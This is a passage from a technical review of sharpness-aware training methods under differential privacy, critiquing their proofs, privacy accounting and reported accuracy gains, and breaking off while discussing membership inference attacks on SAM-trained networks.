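Clipping biases the gradient. Suppose a batch holds two examples whose gradients for a single weight are 3 and −1. Their average is 1, but clipping with C = 1 changes them to 1 and −1, so the update is zero. Knolle, Dorfman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bias-Aware Minimisation* that clipping is the only source of bias, since the noise averages to zero. The noise does, however, make every step erratic. In a network with k weights, the noise vector has length of about σC√k/b, which grows with network size and shrinks with batch size. Raising C reduces the bias but increases the noise in proportion.

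Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Sharpness-Aware Training*, ran SGD on CIFAR-10 with clipping but no noise, and it did worse than ordinary SGD. When they also added noise, the training loss levelled off far above zero.

### Two arguments for flatness

Park and colleagues give one argument about clipping and another about noise. For clipping, they bound the length of each example's gradient near a minimum w*:

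‖∇Lᵢ(w)‖ ≤ λmax‖w − w*‖

Clipping removes whatever length exceeds C. At a flatter minimum, then, fewer gradients would cross the threshold, and those that did would lose less.

The proof expands each example's gradient around w* and sets ∇Lᵢ(w*) to zero on the grounds that w* is a minimum. But a minimum of the average loss only requires the average gradient to be zero. In the earlier example with the losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², the minimum is at w = 0, where the two gradients are −2 and 2. The bound implies that clipping removes nothing there, but clipping with C = 0.1 removes 95% of each gradient.

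The assumption does hold for a network that fits every example exactly, but private training rarely gets that far. When Park and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with DP-SGD, 86% of the gradients exceeded C after the first epoch and 14% still did at the end. Without the assumption, the bound becomes

‖∇Lᵢ(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇Lᵢ(w*)‖ + λᵢ‖w − w*‖

where λᵢ is the largest curvature of example i's own loss near the minimum. Flatness reduces only the second term, and only if the individual losses are flat as well as their average.

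The original bound is also weak at realistic curvatures. Park and colleagues measured a top eigenvalue of 137 after DP-SGD training on CIFAR-10. With that eigenvalue and C = 0.1, the bound rules out clipping only within 0.0007 of the minimum. A single noisy step in their experiments is more than a hundred times that distance.

The argument about noise is sounder. It compares the gradient after a noisy step with the gradient after the same step without noise:

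difference between the two gradients ≤ η × λmax × ‖noise‖

where λmax is the largest curvature on the line between the two end points. This follows from the definition of the Hessian and needs no assumption about a minimum. In the two-weight network, suppose noise of length 0.1 pushes the weights straight across the valley with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient changes by about 0.04 at (1, 1), where the top eigenvalue is 4, and by about 2 at (10, 0.1), where it is 200.

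Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection has less force here. This rescaling leaves a network's function and test error unchanged, but DP-SGD adds noise of a fixed size to the weights, so the rescaled network withstands that noise better or worse than the original.

The bound exaggerates the role of the top eigenvalue because it assumes all the noise falls in the steepest direction. In a large network, little of the random noise lies in that direction, so this argument is a stronger reason to lower the trace than to lower the top eigenvalue.

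### Why DP-SAM queries the batch twice

DP-SAM, as Park and colleagues define it, replaces both of SAM's gradients with noisy ones. It computes a clipped, noisy gradient g̃ at w, moves to w + ρg̃/‖g̃‖, computes a second clipped, noisy gradient there from the same batch, and applies that gradient to w. (They describe their work as the first study of sharpness-aware private training, although *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference* (2021) had already combined SAM with a privacy library.)

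Differentially private training with SAM requires two noisy queries, one for the ascent direction and one for the second gradient, which changes the weights. The ascent direction has to be private because all the examples share the perturbation. Adding one record to the batch changes that direction slightly, which moves the point where SAM computes every other example's gradient. Clipping limits how much the new record's own gradient can add to the sum, but not this indirect effect on the other gradients.

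The extra gradient also takes time. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues processed 3,233 images per second with DP-SGD and 1,777 with DP-SAM.

### What the second query costs

Park and colleagues add the privacy budgets of the two queries and conclude that if DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-private, DP-SAM with the same noise is (2ε, 2δ)-private. They calculate that DP-SAM can get back to (ε, δ) by either raising the noise multiplier 2.06-fold or running only about 24% of the steps. They chose fewer steps, which cut training from 30 epochs to about 7.

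Adding the budgets is valid but wasteful for Gaussian noise. One record can change the first clipped sum by at most C and the second by at most C. If we write the two sums one after the other as a single list, the record changes that list by at most

√(C² + C²) = √2 C

Two releases with noise multiplier σ therefore give the record the same protection as one release with multiplier σ/√2. To restore the protection of a single release at σ, each of the two releases needs √2 (about 1.41) times as much noise.

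Mironov proves the general rule that n Gaussian releases with multiplier σ have the same total privacy loss as one release with multiplier σ/√n. He measures privacy loss by the Rényi divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are and has an adjustable order α. The loss is α/(2σ²) for one Gaussian release, and the losses of successive releases add up. Two releases therefore give α/σ², the same as a single release with multiplier σ/√2. The proof covers releases that depend on earlier ones or are computed from the same data. *Improved Matrix Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2021) derives the same factor directly from the (ε, δ) definition.

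*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) gives an exact formula for the privacy of Gaussian noise. By that formula, a single release with σ = 1.39 is (3, 10⁻⁵)-private, and two such releases together are about (4.5, 10⁻⁵)-private. Simply adding the privacy parameters of the two releases gives a weaker guarantee of (6, 2 × 10⁻⁵).

Park and colleagues reject tighter accounting for DP-SAM because they believe it requires a fresh random sample for every query. Composition has no such requirement. *The Price of Differential Privacy for Low-Rank Factorization* (2016), for example, lists repeated use of the same database among the cases that composition covers. Random sampling does reduce the privacy loss from each query, but two queries on one batch share a single draw, so the reduction can't be applied to each separately. One can instead treat the pair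 as a single query with noise multiplier σ/√2 and apply the reduction to that query.

Their results allow a rough correction, because they also trained DP-SAM for the full 30 epochs with the same noise as DP-SGD and labelled these runs as having twice the budget. They don't state σ, but for batches of 2,048 from 50,000 images, standard accounting gives about 2.6 at ε = 2 and 1.9 at ε = 3. The DP-SAM run that used the noise for ε = 2 therefore had an effective multiplier of 2.6/√2, or 1.84, so its real budget was close to (3, 10⁻⁵) rather than (4, 2 × 10⁻⁵).

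| CIFAR-10 at a budget of about ε = 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DP-SAM, 7 epochs, main results | 61.5% |
| DP-SAM, 7 epochs, appendix | 63.6% |
| DP-SAM, 30 epochs, budget corrected | 66.7% |
| DP-SGD, 30 epochs | 68.4% |

(The two 7-epoch figures differ although the settings appear to be the same.) Better privacy accounting closes about three quarters of the gap between DP-SAM and DP-SGD in the main results, but DP-SAM still does worse. The second query uses less of the privacy budget than Park and colleagues thought, but the noise it requires still seems to reduce accuracy by more than the ascent step raises it.

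### Reusing the last noisy gradient

Park and colleagues' solution, DP-SAT, takes its ascent direction from the previous step:

v = ρg̃ₜ₋₁/‖g̃ₜ₋₁‖

DP-SAT then computes one clipped, noisy gradient at wₜ + v and applies it to wₜ. The previous gradient is already private, so reusing it is post-processing. DP-SAT queries each batch once and has the same privacy budget as DP-SGD. It processes 3,188 images per second, almost as fast as DP-SGD.

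In ordinary training, Xie and colleagues found that reusing the previous step's gradient did worse than SGD. Park and colleagues argue that private training suits this reuse better because small clipping thresholds and large batches make successive gradients more alike. With a clipping threshold of C = 0.1 and batches of 2,048, the cosine similarity between successive clipped gradients averaged 0.26, compared with 0.03 for batches of 32. But they measured this before adding noise, and DP-SAT has to use the noisy gradient.

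Without momentum, the last step was wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − ηg̃ₜ₋₁, so the perturbed point is

wₜ + v = wₜ₋₁ − (η − ρ/‖g̃ₜ₋₁‖)g̃ₜ₋₁

DP-SAT computes its gradient at a point partway back from its current weights to its previous ones.

How much of that direction is noise? The CIFAR-10 network has 530,000 weights. With C = 0.1, b = 2,048 and σ of about 1.9, the noise has a length of

1.9 × 0.1 × √530,000 / 2,048 ≈ 0.07

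(Park and colleagues' equation adds the noise to the average gradient, which would make it 2,048 times longer. Common implementations add it to the sum, as *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) describes, and the code that Park and colleagues released uses one of them, Opacus.)

The clean part of the gradient could be at most 0.1 long, and only if all the examples' gradients reached the threshold and pointed the same way. The cosine of 0.26 suggests that it is far shorter. In an average of 2,048 gradients of length at most 0.1, the part that varies from batch to batch is typically no longer than 0.1/√2,048, or 0.0022. If successive gradients differed only because of this variation, a cosine of 0.26 would mean that the clean average was about 0.003 long or less, and the noise would be more than 20 times as long. The clean average may be longer because the weights also move between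 steps, but even if it were 0.02, noise would make up 92% of the squared length of g̃.

An ascent direction that is mostly noise can point downhill. Where the loss surface mostly curves upwards, a random step tends to raise the loss, so reversing that step tends to lower it. Knolle and colleagues compared DP-SAT's ascent direction with the current batch gradient during training on CIFAR-10, and found that the ascent direction pointed slightly against the gradient.

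DP-SAT also goes back only about 7% of the way along each step. At a learning rate of 2, noise alone makes each step about 0.14 long, while the best radius on this network was 0.01. The experiments used momentum, which adds past gradients to each step, so DP-SAT goes back along only the part that comes from the newest gradient. A variant that goes back along the whole step, including momentum, scored 69.6% at ε = 3, about the same as DP-SAT's 69.9%.

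It is therefore unclear whether DP-SAT's ascent step does what SAM's does. On the quadratic loss ½λx², without clipping, DP-SAT is identical to DP-SGD with extra momentum. The coefficient of this momentum is λρ/‖g̃ₜ₋₁‖, so it is larger in directions of higher curvature. Some of DP-SAT's benefit could come from this extra momentum, though nobody seems to have tested that.

### How much DP-SAT gains

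Park and colleagues trained networks from scratch on four sets of small images, averaging over five random seeds. These are the CIFAR-10 results for the stronger of their two networks:

| Budget | DP-SGD | DP-SAM | DP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 59.4% | 54.0% | 60.1% |
| ε = 2 | 66.3% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| ε = 3 | 68.4% | 61.5% | 69.9% |

DP-SAT beat DP-SGD in all 21 combinations of data set, network and privacy budget, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. This consistency is good evidence that the effect is real in this set-up, though small. Changing the base optimiser from SGD to Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, raised DP-SGD's accuracy at ε = 1 by 2.3 points, compared with 0.7 for DP-SAT.

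Part of the gain also depends on choosing ρ. Park and colleagues tried six values and selected the best for each network and privacy budget. The gain on their other CIFAR-10 network at ε = 3 fell from 1.7 points to 0.8 when they fixed ρ at 0.03. They fixed ρ at 0.01 for the network in the table, but that was the best value at all three budgets, so the comparison doesn't show how an untuned radius would perform. Searching for ρ on private data also uses some of the privacy budget, and the stated budgets cover only a single run.

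The gains mostly disappear when fine-tuning a pretrained network privately. Across 16 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with pretrained vision transformers, DP-SAT was less than half a point ahead in ten and very slightly behind in two. The largest gain was 2.4 points, from 37.4% to 39.8%, on a task where results varied by more than a point between seeds. Park and colleagues attribute the small differences to training for only five epochs.

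The change in flatness was small too. On CIFAR-10 the top eigenvalue fell from 137 with DP-SGD to 130 with DP-SAT, and its ratio to the fifth eigenvalue fell from 1.83 to 1.49. In Foret and colleagues' non-private experiment, SAM cut the top eigenvalue from 24 to 1. A 5% fall in the top eigenvalue lowers the bound on the effect of noise by only 5%, so flatness, at least as measured by the top eigenvalue, does not convincingly explain DP-SAT's gains.

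### Perturbing each example separately

Knolle and colleagues retested DP-SAT in August 2023 with stronger training methods, including batches of 4,096 and several altered copies of each image. They also tested their own method, Bias-Aware Minimisation (BAM), a private form of 1-SAM with a separate ascent step for each example. BAM clips the resulting gradients, sums them and adds noise once.

BAM computes a separate perturbation for each example, so it needs no second query. Given the current weights, each term in the sum depends on only one record, so adding or removing a record still changes the sum by at most C. SAM's ascent step is therefore compatible with the ordinary DP-SGD privacy budget, provided that every example has its own perturbation. BAM takes more computing time, however, because it computes a second gradient for every example.

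| Data set and budget | DP-SGD | DP-SAT | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | 60.9% | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | 67.1% | 67.2% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 10 | 40.3% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, ε = 10 | 15.0% | 14.7% | 20.7% |

DP-SAT's advantage disappears in Knolle and colleagues' experiments, even though they tried 200 random settings to tune its radius. At ε = 1, their plain DP-SGD beats the 60.1% that Park and colleagues reported for DP-SAT. BAM's gains on the two CIFAR datasets are about as small as those originally reported for DP-SAT. Its gain on reduced ImageNet is much larger, but it comes from a single run of each method with little tuning.

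Knolle and colleagues attribute BAM's gains to shorter gradients, not to flatness. To first order, BAM penalises the average length of the individual gradients, so fewer of them exceed the clipping threshold C. The researchers measured much less clipping bias with BAM than with DP-SGD, while DP-SAT left the bias unchanged. This fits the corrected clipping bound, which includes the length of each example's gradient at the minimum. BAM directly reduces this term, which Park and colleagues' proof sets to zero and which may stay large even where the average loss is flat.

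Like DP-SAT, the method in *Deep Learning under Fractional-Order Differential Privacy* (Partohaghighi and Marcia, 2026) reuses past noisy gradients, but it mixes a weighted average of them into each new gradient instead of using them to perturb the weights. Partohaghighi and Marcia report higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than DP-SAT, one of several baselines they tested. They used 5,000 training images and a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, so their results are weak evidence about larger networks.

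### Whether private training ends in sharper places

The case for sharpness-aware private training is stronger if DP-SGD tends to end up in sharp regions. Park and colleagues list DP-SGD's minima as sharp, but they compare it with DP-SAM and DP-SAT, not with ordinary SGD. *DPlis* (2021) followed a run of SGD with clipping but no noise, and found that the run began to move towards sharper regions partway through. The paper suggests that accuracy falls once the weights reach regions too sharp to tolerate the noise. Research on federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, has also reported sharper solutions under differential privacy.

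In *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (December 2025), Hussain and Fang found a more complicated pattern. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the full data set at every step, and tracked the top eigenvalue for up to 5,000 steps. Without privacy, it rose until it passed 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then levelled off. Gradient descent starts to bounce across the valley at this threshold. Smaller learning rates therefore led to sharper solutions, with top eigenvalues from about 40 at the largest rate to about 130 at the smallest.

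With clipping and noise, the outcome depended on both the learning rate and ε:

| Method | Learning rate | Top eigenvalue under differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Largest | Levelled off near the non-private threshold at ε = 16, and above it at ε = 32 and 64 |
| Gradient descent | Smaller | Mostly still rising slowly when training stopped, and often far below non-private levels |
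| Adam | Largest | Levelled off below the non-private threshold |
| Adam | Smaller | Still rising slowly, below the threshold |

For Adam, the threshold applies to the eigenvalue adjusted for the optimiser's rescaling of each weight. A larger ε, which means less noise, led to a sharper solution in every case. Clipping may explain how gradient descent could settle above the usual threshold, because shortening the gradients acts like lowering the learning rate, and a lower rate allows more curvature before training becomes unstable.

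Hussain and Fang argue that their results don't contradict the earlier reports of sharp solutions. Sharpness normally grows as training proceeds, and noise slows training down, so a private run may look flat only because it has made less progress. With more steps, it might become at least as sharp as a non-private run. Their data can't confirm this, since the slow runs stopped before levelling off. Comparing private and non-private networks at the same training loss would remove the difference in progress.

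The experiment also used very weak privacy. Hussain and Fang left out budgets below ε = 16 because training was too slow. At ε = 16, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to almost 9 million, compared with 20 at ε = 3. They tried only one clipping threshold, so the separate effects of clipping and noise remain unknown. If the trend with ε continues below 16, private training at ε = 1 to 3 would end in flatter regions than these runs did, at least for the same number of steps, and SAM would have less sharpness to remove.

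## Other private methods that seek flat minima

DP-SAM needs a second query because it computes its ascent direction from private records and uses that direction for every record in the batch. Several methods avoid one of these two conditions by taking the ascent step on one participant's computer, on public data, in random directions, or separately for each example.

### Clients instead of records

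In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a random sample of m clients. Client i trains on its own data and returns an update Δᵢ, its final weights minus the weights it received. The server adds the average update to the shared weights.

These updates can still reveal information about the data. Client-level differential privacy uses the same definition as before, except that the two data sets differ by all the records of one client. For a given ε and δ, this guarantee is stronger than one that protects a single record, so the privacy budgets here aren't comparable with those in the previous section.

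Each client clips its whole update to a norm of at most C, so adding or removing one client changes the average by at most C/m. This limit holds however the client computed its update, so a client can compute two noiseless gradients per step, as SAM does, without using extra privacy budget. Its perturbations stay on its own computer and don't affect the other clients' gradients in that round.

In 2023, Shi, Liu and colleagues, in *Make Landscape Flatter in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, used this fact to build DP-FedSAM. One round has four steps:

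1. The server samples m clients and sends them the weights.
2. Each client trains on its own batches with ordinary SAM.
3. Each client clips its update to length C and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²C²/m to every entry.
4. The server averages the noisy updates and adds the result to the weights.

After averaging, the noise on each weight has standard deviation σC/m, which is σ times the most that one client can change the average. The privacy guarantee covers only this average. With the paper's settings (σ = 0.95 and m = 50), the effective noise multiplier for a single client's update is only 0.13, so clients who don't trust the server would need to add up their updates cryptographically before the server sees them.

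Shi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the data divided unevenly among 500 clients. DP-FedAvg is the same procedure with SGD inside each client. DP-FedAvg-blurs also limits the length of the updates and sends only part of each one.

| Client-level budget | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedAvg | 38.2% | 43.9% | 46.7% | 49.1% |
| DP-FedAvg-blurs | 39.4% | 46.6% | 50.2% | 52.9% |
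| DP-FedSAM | 39.9% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| DP-FedSAM, sparsified | 39.0% | 49.2% | 53.6% | 56.4% |

SAM adds 1.7 to 4.6 points to DP-FedAvg, but only 0.3 to 1.3 to the strongest baseline. The baseline DP-FedAvg-blurs scores exactly 0.40 points more than a related method, Fed-SMP-topk, at all four privacy budgets, which is very unlikely for separately trained networks. The experiments use δ = 1/500, which is far too loose for 500 clients.

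A further problem is that the ε computed for the plain version doesn't obviously carry over to the sparsified one. *Towards the Flatter Landscape and Better Generalization in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) says that each client keeps only the largest entries of its noisy update and sets the rest to zero before averaging. An entry that few clients keep therefore gets less noise than the privacy calculation assumes.

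Shi and colleagues attribute SAM's gain partly to shorter updates, which clipping shrinks less. But the average length of an update was between about 2 and 3 with either method, and the clipping threshold C was 0.2, so clipping shortened nearly all updates to the same length. Tolerance to noise is a more plausible reason for the gain. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise in each averaged update had a length of about 13, while the useful part had a length of at most 0.2.

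### Flattening the network on public data

Private training often starts from a network pretrained on public data, a step that uses no privacy budget. *DPAdapter* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies a form of SAM during pretraining and then fine-tunes the network with DP-SGD.

They first tested the idea with Zheng and colleagues' version of the perturbation step. They pretrained networks on 90% of CIFAR-100 with different radii, then fine-tuned them privately on the remaining 10% or on CIFAR-10. As the radius grew, the pretrained networks at first kept more of their accuracy when Gaussian noise was added to their weights, then kept less. Accuracy after private fine-tuning rose and fell in the same way. The pretrained networks' accuracy without added noise declined gradually, so with a very large radius DP-SGD started from poor features.

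DPAdapter begins with ordinary training and then uses two separate batches per step. A large batch B₁ supplies the perturbation v, and a batch B₂ of normal size supplies the descent gradient:

w ← w − η∇L_B₂(w + v), where v points along ∇L_B₁(w)

In ordinary training, SAM loses most of its advantage when its two gradients come from different batches. DPAdapter, however, aims to make the weights tolerate noise. A large batch gives a better estimate of the direction that raises the loss on the whole data set, so DPAdapter is closer to n-SAM than to standard SAM.

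Wang and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and two other image sets. At ε = 4, accuracy averaged 77.09% across the three tasks, compared with 72.92% after ordinary pretraining. Both approaches used the same public data, so the gain of 4.2 points comes from the pretraining method.

The method requires public data that resembles the private data, and a hospital with unusual scans may not have any. If the two data sets differ too much, the tolerance to noise may not carry over from one to the other. Pretraining sets are also usually much larger than private ones, so a second gradient doubles the computation in the stage that already needs the most. However, one pretrained network can be used for many private tasks.

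### Random moves and separate moves

*DPlis* needs no public data. It replaces each example's gradient with an average over K random changes to the weights:

gᵢ = (1/K) Σⱼ ∇Lᵢ(w + R(η/b)nⱼ), where each nⱼ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC per weight

It then clips gᵢ and adds noise, as DP-SGD does. The random changes contain no information about the data, so the privacy budget is the same as for DP-SGD.

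With R = 1, each change to the weights is the same size as the noise that one DP-SGD step adds. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so R = 10 corresponds to about 100 steps. DPlis trains the network to do well on average across the weights that privacy noise could produce, whereas SAM trains it to do well at the worst nearby weights. For small changes, DPlis penalises the trace of the Hessian.

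Random perturbations did little in most of the non-private experiments, but those in DPlis are much larger. On CIFAR-10 with R = 10, the standard deviation is 0.0066 per weight. Even for a network with only 10,000 weights, this gives a perturbation of length about 0.66, compared with SAM's default of 0.05.

| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | DP-SGD | DPlis, R = 10 | DPlis, best R |
|---|---|---|---|
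| ε = 2 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 50.9% |
| ε = 5 | 58.5% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| ε = 10 | 61.4% | 63.2% | 64.7% |

These results come from single runs, but five repeats at ε = 5 gave 57.3% to 58.9% for DP-SGD and 60.2% to 61.4% for DPlis with R = 10, so the gain at that ε is real. Sharpness also fell from 564 to 341, by the box measure that Keskar and colleagues used.

The largest reported gains are weaker evidence for DPlis. On a next-word prediction task at ε = 0.65, one network's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2,981 with plain DP-SGD and 579 with DPlis. But plain DP-SGD had reached 1,157 at ε = 0.55 and got worse with further training, so stopping it earlier would have closed much of the gap.

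Bias-Aware Minimisation (BAM), the private form of 1-SAM from the previous section, aims to reduce the bias from clipping rather than the effect of the noise. It takes a separate ascent step for each example, which approximates a penalty on the length of that example's gradient without calculating the Hessian. BAM also penalises gradients that cancel each other across the batch, which a single worst-case step for the whole batch does not.

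Knolle and colleagues claim to prove that shortening any one gradient reduces the clipping bias, but this is not always true. Suppose a batch has gradients 3 and −3 and the clipping threshold C is 1. The average is zero before and after clipping, so there is no bias. If the first gradient shrinks to 2, the true average becomes −0.5 while the clipped average stays at zero, so the bias grows to 0.5. However, the bias can't exceed the average amount by which the gradients are longer than C. BAM lowers that limit, which fits the smaller bias they measured.

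### DP-Flat and language models

Chen, Da and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Fine-tuning of Large Language Models through Flatness*, work mainly with prefix tuning, which leaves a language model's own weights fixed and trains a small set of vectors, called a prefix, added at each layer. They define sharpness using Keskar and colleagues' box measure, applied only to the prefix weights.

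In practice, DP-Flat measures flatness by checking only the points w − s∇L(w) for s between 0 and 1. These points lie downhill from w, so it detects a rise in the loss only if a step overshoots the valley. DP-Flat also takes this measurement at the random starting weights, before any training, so the result reveals little about the minimum that training will reach.

DP-Flat makes three changes to private prefix tuning:

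- It adds an ascent step like SAM's during the first epochs.
- Before training, it removes prefixes one layer at a time, choosing the removal that leaves the lowest sharpness.
- It trains a second copy of the prefix without privacy and penalises the distance between the private copy and this one.

The accuracies for the language model RoBERTa-base at ε = 3 are high:

| Task | Private prefix tuning | Private full fine-tuning | DP-Flat |
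|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 79.0% | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| QNLI | 83.7% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| SST-2 | 91.3% | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| QQP | 80.1% | 83.6% | 86.1% |
| TREC | 78.4% | 79.0% | 82.2% |

At ε = 8, DP-Flat scored between 85.3% and 94.0% on these tasks. But with BERT at ε = 3, private full fine-tuning beat it on four of the five tasks, by up to 26 points.

The stated privacy budgets do not cover all of DP-Flat's uses of the private data. It adds noise to the final gradient but not to the ascent direction, which all the examples share. It also uses private data to choose the layers. The most serious problem is the non-private copy of the model, which comes from the same private records and influences the weights throughout training. Adding one record can change that copy, and with it the gradient of every other example. Chen and colleagues report that a simple attack works no better against DP-Flat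 than against other private training, but resistance to one attack does not establish a value of ε. The comparison with the private baselines is therefore not at equal privacy.

### Flatness first, then DP-SGD

Wang, Zhu and colleagues return to training on private data alone in *Sharpness-Aware Initialization* (USENIX Security 2025), which comes from largely the same group as DPAdapter. They tracked the top eigenvalue during DP-SAT training on handwritten digits. It reached its lowest point early, then rose again while the training loss was still falling. With a smaller ε, the rise began sooner and went further.

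Their method, SAI, therefore uses DP-SAT only at the start and finishes with DP-SGD. It gives the first phase 80% to 90% of the privacy budget, on the grounds that a flat network can tolerate more noise later. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the first phase lasts 10 of the 30 epochs and uses a budget of 0.8. In a test at ε = 2, accuracy was highest when the first phase received 90% of the budget. Giving it 95% produced a flatter network but lower accuracy, because too little budget remained for DP-SGD.

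| Data and network | Budget | DP-SGD | DP-SAT | SAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | ε = 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | ε = 3 | 61.8% | 63.5% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10, network designed for DP | ε = 1 | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, network designed for DP | ε = 3 | 68.4% | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| House numbers, network designed for DP | ε = 1 | 82.3% | 83.1% | 86.3% |
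| House numbers, network designed for DP | ε = 3 | 88.2% | 88.7% | 88.9% |

SAI's advantage over DP-SAT is large at ε = 1 but less than one point at ε = 3. The paper argues that SAI, unlike DPAdapter, needs neither similar public data nor a second gradient, but it gives no accuracy figures for the two methods on the same task.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from flatness. SAI cuts the learning rate from 2.0 to 0.1 when it changes phase, while DP-SGD and DP-SAT keep 2.0 throughout. With a lower learning rate, each step's noise moves the weights less, and that alone could help DP-SGD. Wang and colleagues showed that stopping the ascent steps early improves DP-SAT even when the budget is spread evenly, but they did not test DP-SGD with SAI's learning rates and budget split and no ascent step, which would settle the question. In non-private training, the reverse order works best,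 with SAM at the end.

The paper suggests that SAI could choose when to switch by monitoring the Hessian. This would use some of the privacy budget, although the paper suggests it would use none because the weights are already private. The Hessian of the training loss also depends on the training data. Fixing the switching epoch in advance avoids using the budget for this.

### Gains at the same ε, data and compute

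| Method | Same ε as its baseline | Same data | Gradients per example and step | Gain over its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedSAM | Yes, at client level | Yes | 2 | 1.7 to 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 |
| DPAdapter | Yes | Yes, but both need public data | 2 in pretraining, 1 in private training | 4.2 points on average |
| DPlis, R = 10 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 0.4 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 |
| BAM | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0.4 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
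| DP-Flat | Not established | Yes | 2 at first, plus a non-private run | Not comparable |
| SAI | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.6 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 |

(The SAI figures are for the network designed for DP.)

Only SAI beats DP-SGD with the same privacy budget, data and number of gradients, and only if one ignores the privacy budget used for tuning. Wang and colleagues searched up to 48 combinations of settings for SAI, while the baselines used settings from the DP-SAT paper. When they chose the settings on a different data set, which would use no privacy budget if that data were public, SAI's lead over DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 fell from 3.3 points to between 1.4 and 1.6.

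A fair comparison with the other methods would give DP-SGD the extra computation too. Training for longer would use more of the privacy budget, but DP-SGD can average each example's gradient over several altered copies of the image before clipping, which takes only more computing time. Knolle and colleagues gave every method 16 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so BAM's small gains there come on top of the improvement from averaging, although BAM still computed twice as many gradients. The DPlis experiments did not include DP-SGD with ten copies per image, so they don't show whether computing ten gradients at randomly shifted weights works better than computing them on ten altered copies.

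## Membership inference against models trained with SAM

Most networks are trained without differential privacy, and attackers can test what such a network reveals about its training data. In membership inference, an attacker with a record and access to a trained network tries to work out whether the record was in the training set. If a hospital trained the network on records of patients with a particular disease, a correct guess can reveal a diagnosis.

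Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* that SAM makes these attacks easier, although one would expect it to make them harder because it narrows the generalisation gap. They added stronger attacks and a theory when they revised the paper in January 2026.

### How the attacks work

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define membership inference as a game. A coin flip decides whether the attacker sees a record from the training set (a member) or a new one, and the attacker guesses which it is. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. The attacker's advantage is the first rate minus the second. With equal numbers of members and non-members,

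attack accuracy = ½(1 + advantage)

so random guessing scores 50%.

Threshold attacks work because networks are usually more confident about examples they trained on. The attacker chooses a confidence cut-off and labels every record above it a member of the training set. Some versions use the entropy of the network's output, which is low when one class gets nearly all the probability, and others train a small neural network to make the decision.

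A single threshold works badly for easy records, because a network may assign high confidence to an ordinary picture of a horse whether or not it trained on that picture. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), setting a separate threshold for each record makes the attack much stronger. Shadow-model attacks do this by training many similar networks, some with the record and some without it.

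The best-known shadow-model attack is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). It fits one Gaussian to the record's scores in the shadow networks that trained on it and another to its scores in the other shadow networks, then compares how likely the target network's score is under each. Suppose a score that rises with confidence averages 6 with the record and 3 without it, both with standard deviation 1. A score of 5.5 is then about 20 times as likely if the target network trained on the record. If the scores without the record had a standard deviation of 0.7, the ratio would be about 360.

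Attack accuracy can hide serious leaks. An attack that identifies 10% of the members with no false positives, and calls every other record a non-member, has an accuracy of 55%, the same as an attack that does slightly better than chance on every record. The first is much worse for the people it identifies. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

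### Why a smaller gap should mean less leakage

The expectation that SAM should help rests partly on a theorem by Yeom and colleagues. They consider an attacker who calls a record a non-member with probability equal to its loss divided by B, the largest possible loss. Members tend to have lower losses, and the attacker's advantage is exactly

(average loss on new data − average loss on training data) / B

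If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the advantage is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

This result gives the advantage of one simple attack and does not limit the advantage of any other, although Kim and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on threshold attacks. Yeom and colleagues also prove that overfitting isn't necessary for leakage. They construct a training algorithm that hides membership information in the network's outputs on secret queries, while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

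### What Kim and colleagues measured

For each data set and optimiser, Kim and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of the data. They attacked one network at a time, used the others as shadow models, and averaged the results over ten attacks. Purchase100 contains shopping records and Texas100 contains records of hospital stays. These are the results for LiRA:

| Data set | Test accuracy, SGD and SAM | Attack accuracy, SGD and SAM | True positives at 0.1% false positives, SGD and SAM |
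|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3%, 93.1% | 64.2%, 66.7% | 8.8%, 12.5% |
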